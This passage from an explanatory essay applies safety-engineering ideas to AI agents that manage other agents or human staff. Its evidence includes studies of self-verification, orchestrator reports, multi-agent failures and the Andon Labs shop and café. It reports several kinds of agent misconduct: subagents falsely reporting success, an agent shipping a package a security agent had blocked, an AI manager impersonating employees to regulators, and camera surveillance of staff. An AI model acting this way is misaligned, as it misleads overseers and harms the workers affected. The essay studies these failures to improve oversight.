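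*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a manager's usual task, which is to accept or reject a proposal. Six small models answered questions about medical images and then judged answers, including their own, in a fresh context that did not reveal which model had written them. They accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. After the researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of a judge accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it had written the answer itself. A fresh context was therefore not enough to make a copy independent. Even when the models started again without seeing the proposed answer, they repeated the error, or gave an answer compatible with it, 79% of the time.

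### What a second instance can still add

A copy of a model can catch some errors, because a model does not give exactly the same answer every time. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 deliberate errors in total. The same model found 56 of the errors when it reviewed the work in a new session, and a second review in another new session raised the total to 64. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did the second review instead, the total was 85.

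The other model's advantage may have come from ability as much as from independence, since GPT-5.4 found 64 errors in a single review, as many as Opus 4.6 found in two. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. A program determined which errors each review had found, and Song did not check the results by hand.

Giving the second instance a different task helps more reliably than asking it for another opinion. Jin and colleagues designed a check that splits the work among separate contexts of the same model. The model first answers the question about an image again without seeing the proposed answer, and turns any disagreement into a specific thing to look for in the image. A fresh instance looks for it without seeing either answer, and the proposed answer is accepted only if this observation supports it. The procedure accepted wrong answers 14.6 percentage points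 less often than the best alternative that also judged independently of the proposed answer.

Changing the form of the work has a smaller effect. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) compared pairs of formal specifications, which state precisely what a program should do. When both specifications in a pair were wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25% of the time if the model wrote both in one formal language and 22% of the time if it used two. On a second set of problems, the rates were 10% and 6%.

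Cash had its own instructions and targets, but it judged many of the same requests as Claudius with the same inclination to please. Anthropic suspects this inclination came from training the models to be helpful. Other companies also train their models to be helpful, so a chief executive agent running on another company's model might have been nearly as generous. A more promising design would give the second agent the supplier's invoice and the payment record, and have it calculate the profit on the sale before it saw the customer's plea or Claudius's recommendation.

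## Orchestrators that know their subagents only through reports

Seymour Cash managed one agent and could refuse its requests in advance. In many other systems, an AI manager called an orchestrator divides a task among several agents, called subagents, and combines their results. The orchestrator sees their work only afterwards, through reports the subagents write. It seldom receives anything like the supplier's invoice that could have corrected Cash.

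### How an orchestrator works

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the system behind Claude's Research feature, which answers a user's question by searching the web and other sources. It works in six steps:

1. The orchestrator, which Anthropic calls the lead agent, plans its approach. It saves the plan to an external memory, because the system cuts off the agent's context once it exceeds 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process).
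2. It splits the question into parts and writes an instruction for each subagent.
3. It starts the subagents, typically three to five at once. Each one searches, judges what it has found and searches again, in a context window of its own.
4. Each subagent condenses its findings and returns them.
5. The orchestrator combines the findings and decides whether to start more subagents, change the plan or stop.
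6. A separate agent matches the claims in the answer to sources, and the user receives the result.

In STAMP's terms, the second step is the downward channel and the fourth is the upward channel. Anthropic first had trouble with the downward channel. Its lead agent wrote instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", and one subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic now has the lead agent specify an objective, an output format, the tools and sources to use, and the limits of the task. Slides from UT Austin present these four items as a contract. In the slides' example, a subagent must find out why a schedule PDF is out of date, return the cause with the exact file and line as evidence, and stop after one testable cause or 12 minutes.

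The upward channel is slower. At the time, the lead agent waited for each set of subagents to finish and could not steer them while they worked, so a subagent that misunderstood an instruction carried on uncorrected until it finished. Anthropic also noticed that small changes to the lead agent could alter the subagents' behaviour unpredictably, which is consistent with the first prediction, that flaws in a high controller affect everything beneath it.

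Companies accept these problems because the arrangement can work very well. On Anthropic's internal research test, a Claude Opus 4 lead agent with Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. Some of the gain came from using more tokens. Multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and in a separate web-browsing test, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

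### What a report leaves out

A subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000, according to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a digest of the company's guidance. If it used 40,000 and returned 1,500, the orchestrator would receive less than 4% of the text. A supervisor who had watched the work would also know about details the summary might omit, such as a page that failed to load, two conflicting figures or an abandoned search.

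The subagent chooses what goes into the 4% that the orchestrator uses to judge how well it did. This can mislead the orchestrator even when the subagent is honest. A subagent that has mistaken an old price list for the current one will confidently report the old price, because its summary is based on the same mistake as its work.

Designers often deliberately leave a subagent's process out of its report. Deep Agent SDK's *Subagents Are Context Compression Functions, Not Team Members* gives a sample instruction for a subagent to return a summary of two or three sentences, some key points and the sources, and not to include its search queries, intermediate reasoning or tool-call history. The format has no field for sources that the subagent couldn't open or claims that it didn't check. An orchestrator that receives three key points and two links can't tell whether the search was thorough or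 ended early.

Some information disappears before any agent has judged it. *Orchestral AI* (Roman and Roman, 2026) describes an agent-building toolkit whose optional functions shorten a tool's output or have a model summarise it. If a test program prints 3,000 lines and shortening the output removes the one line with a warning, the subagent can truthfully report that it saw no warnings.

Losses also multiply when there are several levels. Suppose a subagent notices something dangerous, and each summary on the way up preserves the warning with probability 0.8. After three summaries, the chance that the warning remains is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51. To get nine out of ten warnings to the top, each summary would have to preserve about 96.5%. The calculation assumes that every summary is equally risky, which may be too pessimistic, since a warning clear enough to survive the first summary will probably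 survive the second. It may also be too optimistic, because a summary can keep a warning but weaken it, so that "the data may be corrupt" becomes "some data quality issues" and later "minor caveats apply".

Averages also hide how much damage a failure did. Suppose that 50 subagents each update one customer's records, and 49 succeed. The orchestrator reports a success rate of 98%, whether the remaining subagent did nothing or deleted the whole customer database. If each successful update is worth $100 and the deletion costs $50,000, the run with the deletion lost $45,100. If the subagent that deleted the database had reported success, the reported rate would have been 100%. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which a later section covers, went wrong over a different kind of average, that of people's incomes.

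### The Columbia briefings

Human organisations lose warnings in the same way. During the launch of the space shuttle Columbia on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. NASA and its contractors formed a team of engineers to assess the damage. The engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue their requests, so the team relied on calculations, including a model called Crater that engineers had fitted to impacts by much smaller objects.

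The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, traced what happened to the engineers' doubts. In the title of one slide, the engineers wrote that test data indicated "conservatism", meaning that the model tended to overstate damage. In the slide's last lines, they gave the estimated volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the 3 cubic inches used in the tests. The manager who heard this briefing then gave a short oral version to the mission's management team. He mentioned possible damage to the heat-resistant tiles but said that the analysis did not indicate a burn-through, and the team treated the strike as a matter for repairs after landing. On 1 February the shuttle broke up during re-entry, killing all seven crew members.

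The uncertainty could be lost without anyone in this chain lying. The engineers disclosed the number, the manager gave a fair account of their conclusion, and the team above acted on that account. Several engineers at the briefing felt that managers had listened for the answer and not for the uncertainty behind it. A language model that condenses a subagent's report could easily keep the conclusion and omit the reasons to doubt it, because the conclusion is short and answers the question, while the reasons take up space.

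Summarising was only one of the causes. Foam had hit shuttles before without disaster, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. In the board's view, they also expected the engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. Photographs would have mattered because they would have shown the wing itself to people who were not inclined to worry about the analysis.

### Failures that researchers have counted

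*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 failure modes, drawn from a close reading of 150 traces, the step-by-step records of what agents did. A language model then used the list to label 1,642 traces from seven popular multi-agent frameworks. Human experts who applied the list agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). Verification failures, such as an output that nobody properly checked, made up 23.5% of the total. The rest were faults in system design and misunderstandings between agents.

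These percentages give every failure equal weight, and the models are now old. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes a prediction by Cemri and colleagues that better models would not be enough, because even an organisation of capable individuals can fail badly if its structure is flawed. That prediction can now be compared with evidence from newer models.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios, with models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. The scenarios included legal work, customer records, security incidents and contract negotiations. Each agent ran in its own container with private documents and tools, and could learn about the others' work only through messages. A lead agent submitted the final result. The researchers could compare the messages with logs of what each agent had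 done.

They found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, though agents sometimes repeated a calculation. One lead agent wrote "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" based on website text that another agent had quoted, without opening any of the four. When an agent wrongly reported that it had no web access, the others accepted this and stopped trying.

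Some agents also falsely reported success. In a contract negotiation, a specialist agent reported "Approved and filed", but its lead found no record of an approval in the designated place. Written results also contained false statements about what was missing. An agent working on an antitrust case listed an expert's report as "not provided" when another agent in the directory had it and the lead had never asked. Lead agents often submitted their work before the others had replied, more often in larger teams.

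Much of this did not show in the overall scores. In one dispute over a service failure, both sides filed the same $24,000 settlement, which passed all ten checks on the outcome. But the supplier's agent scored four out of ten for conduct because it had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the failure. In the negotiations, 73 of 175 valid agreements matched on paper but missed gains that both sides could have shared.

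This strongly supports the third prediction, that a high controller depends on condensed reports, and the fifth, that correction needs a channel outside the flawed controller. It is more limited as evidence about orchestrators because the agents worked for different people or companies, some of them rivals, so a lead agent had less authority over the others than an orchestrator has over its subagents. Shekkizhar and colleagues also used automated tagging with human checks, which they acknowledge may have missed things, and they make claims about which failures occur, not how often. Still, agents that fail to check a rival's claims seem unlikely to be stricter with their own subagents.

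*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two cases from an experiment in which teams of agents estimated probabilities. In a team that worked in sequence, the later stages committed to a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. In a team whose members criticised one another, a correct minority view disappeared under pressure to agree. An orchestrator that received only the final estimate would have seen confidence in the first case and agreement in the second.

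### The case for condensing and for central checks

But an orchestrator, like a human manager, can't read everything. *Lost in the Maze* (2025) examined open-source research agents on a difficult web-search test. They failed on more than half of the questions, mostly because they ran out of room in the context window. An orchestrator that took in the complete logs of 50 subagents would have the same problem.

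An orchestrator can also catch errors by noticing when its subagents' reports conflict. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the most systematic comparison of team structures. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, with the same tools and matched computing budgets, for a total of 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure. In one structure, the agents worked independently and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In another, an orchestrator reviewed their work. In a third, the agents debated as equals.

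| Structure | Tasks solved | Trace-level error factor | Rate of omitted context |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 15.8–25.2% |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 17.2 | 24.1% |
| Orchestrator | 46.3% | 4.4 | 8.3% |
| Debate among equals | 47.7% | 7.8 | 11.2% |

The last column counts errors in which an agent failed to account for something already established. The orchestrator reduced these errors more than any other structure did, which is evidence that an additional level does not always lose information. When several reports overlap, one may contain what another left out.

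Kim, Gu and colleagues define the error factors of 17.2 and 4.4 as the extra computational work caused by coordination failures, which they estimate from the text the agents produced. The factors do not measure wrong answers, and the differences in failure rates are small. A single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, independent agents on 63.0% and orchestrated teams on 53.7%, which is 1.18 and 1.01 times the single agent's rate. The error factor also had no significant effect on performance once the researchers took other features of the teams into account.

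On average, orchestrated teams did about as well as a single agent, but results varied widely by task. They did 80.8% better on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, and 50.3% worse on a planning task in which each step depended on the last. Anthropic's much larger gain on its own test is compatible with these results, since its system could use more tokens than a single agent and the teams in this study could not.

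*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a formal reason why central checking helps. It assumes that each of n subagents errs independently with probability p, and that any uncaught error spoils the result. Without checking, the result is spoiled with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 64% for 50 subagents that each err 2% of the time. If the orchestrator catches each error with probability d, the chance that a given subagent leaves an uncaught error falls from p to p(1 − d). With d = 0.75, the chance of a spoiled result falls to 22%.

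The result depends on d, which is limited by what the orchestrator can observe. If a report contains no trace of an error and no other report contradicts it, d is zero for that error, however capable the orchestrator is. The formula also implies that a team of n agents can't fail more than n times as often as one agent. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites the factors of 17.2 and 4.4 alongside its own result, but the main comparison used teams of at most four agents, so 17.2 can't be the ratio of a team's failure rate to a single agent's.

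A central orchestrator can also spread errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that an error quickly saturated groups of agents that communicated through a hub, but accumulated more slowly in decentralised groups. Central checking can still help, because an orchestrator that tests the reports it receives can stop an error from spreading. If it accepts them untested, it will pass the error to every agent. The runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied suggest that agents accept what they are told by default.

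One inexpensive improvement is to use the better model for the subagents. *What Does Information Theory Say About Designing Agentic Systems?* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory, reports that the choice of model for writing the summary matters more than the size of the model that reads it. Kim, Gu and colleagues found something similar on a web-browsing test, where strong subagents under a weak orchestrator did better than weak subagents under a strong one. Both results concern how well a system answers the question it was asked. Safety warnings usually fall outside that question, so a summariser that is excellent at staying on topic might be more likely to drop them.

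### Four remedies

An orchestrator can read a sample of the raw work. In Anthropic's system, subagents can save their full output to files and send the orchestrator only a reference, which avoids what Anthropic calls a "game of telephone". Agents apparently don't open the files unprompted, so the system should require it. Sampling is good for measuring how reliable the reports are in general. If ten of the 50 subagents have filed false reports, an orchestrator that reads five logs at random has a 69% chance of finding at least one of them, but if only one subagent has done damage, the chance of finding it is 10%.

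Independent measurements are better at catching a single disaster. A program that counts the records in the database before and after the run would detect the deletion, whatever the subagent reported. But someone has to know in advance what to measure. In the tests by Shekkizhar and colleagues, verification happened only where the system enforced it, for example by automatically rejecting a result whose numbers differed too much from the expected ones. A second opinion from a copy of the same model is a poor substitute, as Project Vend and the experiments on shared errors showed.

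People can also supply measurements. Anthropic's human testers noticed that its early agents chose websites optimised for search engines over more authoritative sources, such as academic PDFs. Its automated tests had missed this. Users also complained that agents failed to find obvious information, and the company could not tell why until it started recording full traces.

Exception reports let a subagent send a warning straight to the top, outside the normal summary. In the constructed example, reducing the number of summaries a warning must pass through from three to one raises its chance of arriving from 51% to 80%. However, the subagent must first recognise that something is wrong, and a low reporting threshold would send the orchestrator too many alarms. The orchestrator can also interpret the absence of a warning only if each subagent has to state what it checked and what it did not.

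Even a clear warning can be ignored if the agent giving it has no authority to enforce it. In a software scenario run by Shekkizhar and colleagues, a security agent marked a malicious package with the word BLOCK, and the agent responsible for the release shipped it anyway. The auditors at Bhopal had been in much the same position. A block enforced by the software would have stopped the release without the release agent's agreement, but it would also stop legitimate work whenever the security agent blocked something by mistake.

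The remaining option is to check outcomes. Anthropic recommends this for agents that change things over many steps, because two agents may reach the same correct result by different routes. Checking outcomes also catches faults that no report could reveal. Suppose one subagent renames a database column while another writes a program that uses the old name. Both can truthfully report that their part works. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) draws the same lesson about AI systems in general that Leveson drew from the chemical reactor.

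Outcome checks come too late to save a deleted database with no backup, and they can miss bad conduct that produces a good outcome, as in the $24,000 settlement. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) proposes a test for which rules a system should enforce while it runs. The system must be able to observe the event before or as it happens, the rule must be clear enough to automate, and there must be time to intervene without defeating the task. If any of these conditions is unmet but the logs can later establish what happened, the rule belongs in an audit. Koch and Wellbrock derived the test from 24 existing sources and did not evaluate it experimentally, but it sorts the examples here sensibly. "Never delete the customer database" meets all three conditions, so the software should block the command and not rely on any agent's report. "Do not understate the uncertainty" is not clear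 enough to automate, so someone would have to read the engineers' last few lines.

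## AI managers of human staff at Andon Market and Andon Café

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the usual definition of supervisory control in *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control* (1992): one or more people program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer runs the control loop through its own sensors and actuators. Sheridan divides the person's job into planning, teaching the computer, monitoring it, intervening when something goes wrong, and learning from the result. For example, a pilot sets the autopilot's altitude and heading, watches the instruments, and takes over if the aircraft does something unexpected.

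Andon Labs, the company that ran Project Vend with Anthropic, opened two small businesses in April 2026 that reverse this arrangement. An AI agent called Luna manages Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, and another called Mona manages Andon Café in Stockholm. The agents plan the work and instruct the human staff, who tell them what is happening on the premises and do the physical work.

### Who controls what

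According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices, advertised the jobs and interviewed applicants by phone, sometimes offering work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. Mona started in much the same way. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reports that it applied for permits, created the menu, found suppliers and concluded that it needed a person to make the coffee.

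The shop's control structure has three levels above the shop itself:

| Controller | What it decides | How it learns what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Andon Labs | Goal, budget, major decisions, employment contracts | Conversation logs, requests for approval |
| Luna | Stock, prices, staff schedules, workplace rules | Security cameras, email, phone |
| Human staff | How to carry out the day's work | Being in the shop |

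Andon Labs is the legal employer and has the final say. Luna told Sherwood News that one Andon Labs staff member approves certain things, and that it asks a board to approve major decisions such as changing the opening hours. In its post *On Running a Real Business*, Luna wrote that no human approves some decisions, including staff schedules.

In Sheridan's arrangement, a person can usually take over when the computer fails. The shop's staff could not do this one day in June, when two doctors from the digital psychiatry division of a Boston hospital tried to buy mugs. Customers order by picking up a blue telephone and talking to Luna, but Luna was offline. The employee on duty could see the mugs but could not accept cash, a card or an online payment, because nobody had authorised it. The doctors spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna over payment links that didn't work, and the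 mugs they eventually received were broken.

### Seventeen late arrivals

In the shop's best-known episode, an employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. The fullest account is by TechFeed, a Japanese technology site that summarises a report by The Decoder. Six days before hiring anyone, Luna had written an employee handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal warning, and further ones to dismissal. Andon Labs says in a blog post, quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), that the handbook then "disappeared" from Luna's memory.

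Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. On one of these shifts, an employee working alone opened the shop 68 minutes late. The same employee had also bought snacks for personal use on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

Eventually Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook and for grounds for dismissal. Luna found the rules but proposed only a verbal warning. A researcher pointed out that there had already been several formal discussions, including a written warning. Luna went through the full history and recommended dismissal, with a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan as the alternative. According to Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026), Luna advised delivering the news in a conversation, so a human had to do it. Andon Labs staff reviewed the recommendation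 and carried it out.

Andon Labs called this the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human employee. That overstates Luna's role, because people prompted, corrected, reviewed and carried out the decision. The company acknowledged in its post that it had to remind Luna to act. The wording of the reminder also matters, because an employer who asks a manager to look for grounds for dismissal suggests fairly clearly what the answer should be. In The Next Web's milder version of the request, Luna was to find its rules and then assess whether the employee was still a good fit.

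The reports also disagree about earlier warnings. The Next Web writes that Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months, and Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* mentions a formal warning. But TechFeed also cites an earlier Andon Labs post, according to which Luna and Mona together had given no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. The two posts may cover different periods, or friendly reminders may be counted as warnings in only one of them. If the written warning did exist, Luna had lost track of the employee's record as well as its own rule, since it would otherwise hardly have proposed a verbal warning next.

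It is also unclear which model made the decision. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while TechFeed names Claude Opus 4.8. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows that by December a screen in the shop displayed the name Claude Fable 5.2. Andon Labs has evidently changed the model at least once, so the model that overlooked the lateness may not be the one that recommended dismissal.

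In STAMP's terms, the handbook was a sound constraint that its controller had stopped enforcing. The correction came from people outside Luna's control loop who knew the employee's history independently. This fits the fifth prediction, that correction needs a channel that bypasses the flawed controller. Unlike the auditors at Bhopal, they also had the authority to act on what they knew.

### Requests, photographs and eggs

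Luna and Mona approved all 26 of the leave requests they received. That record alone is weak evidence of unusual leniency, because a human manager who approves 95% of requests would also approve 26 in a row about a quarter of the time. Stronger evidence comes from The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*, which reports that Luna granted days off even when the shop had to close as a result. Luna had said that changing the opening hours was a matter for the board, yet approving a leave request could close the shop for a whole day. The limit on discounts in Project Vend had the same kind of gap.

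One of the agents also approved a month of work without a day off, but humans reversed the decision. TechFeed describes a similar case in which Luna scheduled seven-day weeks, which may have broken California labour law. The state can require extra pay for a seventh consecutive day, and Andon Labs would have been liable for it as the employer.

Luna was stricter about phones, and tightened the handbook's rules after security camera images showed an employee using one at work, according to the business magazine SUCCESS. A still image can show that somebody is holding a phone, but not whether they are using it for work. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, lists the surveillance as a direct harm to the staff.

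The agent acted on a picture of a phone but overlooked 17 late arrivals. Andon Labs' explanation is that current agents follow direct instructions well but are poor at retaining knowledge over long periods and at acting unprompted. A leave request calls for an answer, and a camera image shows the agent the phone, but a manager notices a pattern of lateness only by keeping count. An agent that mostly responds to messages is therefore especially likely to omit a control action that nobody has asked for.

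At the café, most of the errors concerned the physical world. Willison (2026) relays Andon Labs' account that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff explained that they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put these purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame", where customers could see them. The staff were correcting their manager's mistakes, and the shelf preserved evidence that is usually hidden when subordinates make such corrections quietly.

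Mona made a more serious error in communicating with those above it in the control structure. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. This gave the regulators false feedback about who was responsible for the emails' contents, and the two employees could have had to answer for statements they never made.

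These failures have different causes in STAMP:

| Failure | Effect on staff | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Handbook not applied to late arrivals | Lenient | Constraint lost from memory, incomplete record |
| Leave granted although the shop had to close | Lenient | No constraint linking leave to opening hours |
| A month of work without a day off | Lenient in form, possibly harmful | Constraint on rest missing or not enforced |
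| Phone rules tightened after camera images | Strict | No constraint on the use of camera images |
| 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove | Extra work | False process model |
| Emails in employees' names | Possible blame | No constraint on identity, false feedback to a regulator |

Most of the decisions about staff were lenient, and only the phone rule resembles the ruthless AI boss people tend to expect. The decisions had mixed causes. A better memory would have helped the agent with the late arrivals and perhaps with the stove, but not with the leave requests, because the agent knew what it was approving.

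### The same decisions on other models

Andon Labs replayed the dismissal decision on seven models, three times each. Four models recommended dismissal every time, and more capable models tended to recommend it more consistently. GPT-5.6 Terra never did. Andon Labs also tested the older GPT-4o after someone on X predicted that it would not fire anyone. It recommended dismissal in 20% of runs. GPT-4o was notorious for flattering its users, so this fits the idea that leniency and sycophancy occur together.

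Three runs per model are too few to establish much about any one model. A model that recommends dismissal 80% of the time has about a 50% chance of recommending it in all three runs, and one that recommends it a third of the time has about a 30% chance of never recommending it. A replay also tests only the recommendation, not whether another model would have kept count of the late arrivals during months of running a shop, which Luna failed to do.

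The replays of the next hiring decision are more informative because almost all the models made the same mistake. Luna was looking for a replacement, and the applicant's record raised several concerns. In all 21 replays, the models recommended hiring the applicant and treated frequent job changes as a sign of broad experience. Once Andon Labs reminded them of the trouble with the previous employee, 18 of the 21 recommended checking references first. Luna could not reach any of the referees. It arranged a paid trial shift anyway and recommended hiring the applicant, as did 17 of the 21 replays. Andon Labs then required one confirmed reference, and the applicant did not get the job.

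The models could state the right constraint and then ignore it when it became inconvenient. This is good evidence for the fourth prediction, about missing or unenforced constraints. It also suggests that changing the model would not have helped much here. However, a rule the agent could not waive worked on the first attempt.

### When leniency is unsafe

The harm from a lenient gift shop manager is mostly financial. The Hustle puts the shop's loss at $62,000 after four months. Rent, at $7,500 a month, would account for $30,000 of that. An employee who spoke to Pirate Wires described the work as "the easiest job I've ever had" and Luna as "a damn near non-entity". The employee worried more about the lack of profit than about the dismissal.

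The same habits would be dangerous in a hazardous workplace, where much of a supervisor's job is to say no. Rules on rest are the clearest example. They exist because tired people make mistakes they don't notice, and others may get hurt. An employee who wants the money may be glad to work 30 days in a row, and a manager who agrees is being kind in a way, but the employee's consent doesn't remove those risks. At Moerdijk, management assigned people to the restart who lacked the required qualifications, and an agent that tends not to refuse willing volunteers could easily do the same.

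The danger can stay hidden when a manager considers each leave request separately. Suppose a control room has six qualified operators and needs four on duty, and the manager approves every request without comparing it with the others. If each operator independently asks for a given day off with probability 0.1, three or more will be away on about 1.6% of days, or six days a year. On the day before a public holiday, when each asks with probability 0.5, the chance is 66%. The policy would look harmless for months and then fail on a day when too many operators want the same day off. Each approval would also look reasonable by itself, so a reviewer who read the requests one at a time might never see the problem.

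Strictness can also be dangerous, because people who expect punishment hide their mistakes. For this reason, many airlines and hospitals promise not to punish staff who report their own errors. An agent that answers "no worries" when somebody is late might hear about more problems than a stern human would, but the benefit depends on what the manager does with the information. Luna forgave the late arrivals but didn't record most of them, so it gave up discipline without keeping much of the information that leniency can provide.

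### Andon Labs' defence

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Business Insider that a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner. He argued that the attendance policy had been clear, that the decision was neither illegal nor unethical, and that the experiment did not show AI to be more ruthless than people. His comparison with a human boss seems right, since few managers would put up with 17 late arrivals in 23 shifts. However, the employee might have behaved differently if a manager had objected to the third late arrival.

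As a second safeguard, the company employs all the staff itself, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. Hanna Petersson of its technical staff told AFP that the company wants to find out, before the practice becomes common, what ethical questions arise when an AI employs people. If AI managers are coming, it is better to discover failures such as losing their own handbooks in a shop with three employees than in a much larger workplace.

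These protections come from human oversight, yet the company writes in its description of itself on Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* that "safety from humans in the loop is a mirage." At Andon Market, humans in the loop stopped a bad hire, prompted the dismissal and made sure that someone checked it. Andon Labs may mean that such oversight won't survive once agents run thousands of businesses, which is plausible, but its own record so far is fairly good evidence that oversight works.

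Andon Labs also didn't follow its stated rule for intervening. According to Ynet, citing Time magazine, the company's staff step in only when the AI makes an illegal or unethical decision. But they also stepped in when the AI failed to discipline a late employee, which was neither illegal nor unethical. Because the company intervenes on unwritten grounds like this, it is hard to say how the shop would have done without help.

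Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing for Andon Labs. The company benefits from the publicity, and it is the source for almost everything known about the agents' decisions. But much of what it has published is embarrassing to it, and the two doctors and the employee gave Pirate Wires independent accounts of an unreliable manager.

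Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the café had drawn the attention of Sweden's labour protection authorities, which are among the strictest in Europe, and had passed their inspection. This is evidence that staff can have decent working conditions under an AI manager. It is weaker evidence about Mona's judgement, because Andon Labs backs the contracts and an inspector looking for mistreatment has little reason to object to a manager who approves every leave request.

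### Do people obey an AI supervisor?

The second prediction, that harm comes through lower controllers that obey correctly, depends on whether people do what an AI tells them. Staff at the two businesses seem to have felt free to argue with their AI managers, at least about eggs. In a 2025 survey by the benefits company Businessolver, cited by SUCCESS, 42% of workers said they would be comfortable reporting to an AI manager, up from 26% a year earlier, but that doesn't mean they would obey one.

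Cormier, Newman and colleagues tested obedience in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013). They gave 27 people the pointless task of changing the extensions of computer files by hand, in batches that grew to thousands. Participants knew they could leave at any time, but their supervisor, either a human or a small humanoid robot, urged them to continue when they protested. With the human, 86% kept going for the full 80 minutes. The robot had much less authority, but it still persuaded 46% of its group to do the same.

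In *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023) also found a difference. Across four experiments with 1,701 participants in total, people were consistently less willing to follow an unethical instruction from an AI supervisor than from a human one. One explanation the data supported was that people saw less of a mind in the AI supervisor. If this holds in real workplaces, human staff would give some protection against an AI manager with a bad goal, because they would refuse its unethical instructions more often than a human manager's.

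An emergency can reverse this. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room and then filled the corridor with artificial smoke. Half of the participants had just seen the robot make navigation errors. With little time to think and nobody else to ask, all 26 still followed it towards an unfamiliar exit instead of returning to the door they had come in through.

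In the two experiments on unpleasant or unethical orders, participants could tell that something was wrong with the order, whereas the evacuees were uncertain and the robot appeared to know the way. Most of the dangerous instructions in Leveson's accidents were like the robot's, with no obvious sign that they were wrong. For example, the people who killed the Black Hawk pilots followed a radio list that looked ordinary. People's reluctance to obey machines would have helped little in such cases. None of these experiments involved a paid job, and a worker who depends on an AI manager for next week's shifts has more to lose by arguing than a volunteer in a laboratory.

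### A machine that pilots must obey

Aviation has given a machine authority over people for decades. The collision-avoidance system TCAS can order an airliner's pilot to climb or descend. Since the 2002 collision over southern Germany, international rules have explicitly required the pilot to follow that order even if the air traffic controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

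This authority is very narrow. TCAS measures the range and altitude of nearby aircraft through their transponders, and typically issues an order 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. It orders only vertical movements. If both aircraft carry the system, the two units coordinate so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. TCAS does not order a descent close to the ground, where it could be fatal. Engineers have tested the logic in a very large number of simulated encounters. Every order expires within about a minute, when the pilot can see whether it worked.

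It makes sense to make such orders binding because nobody has time to discuss them, and two pilots who each use their own judgement may choose the same direction. A dismissal, a staff schedule or a food order can wait a day while someone checks it, so the case for obeying Luna without review is much weaker, even without considering its record.

People don't always obey binding orders, either. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes radar data on how pilots in the Boston area responded to the system's orders to climb. Only 13% responded as quickly and strongly as the system's logic assumes. Another 63% moved in the right direction but more slowly or gently, and 24% moved in the opposite direction, in some cases probably because they could see the other aircraft and judged the order unnecessary. Designers who expect people to follow a machine's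 instructions exactly will often be wrong, even when those people are trained professionals with only seconds to act.

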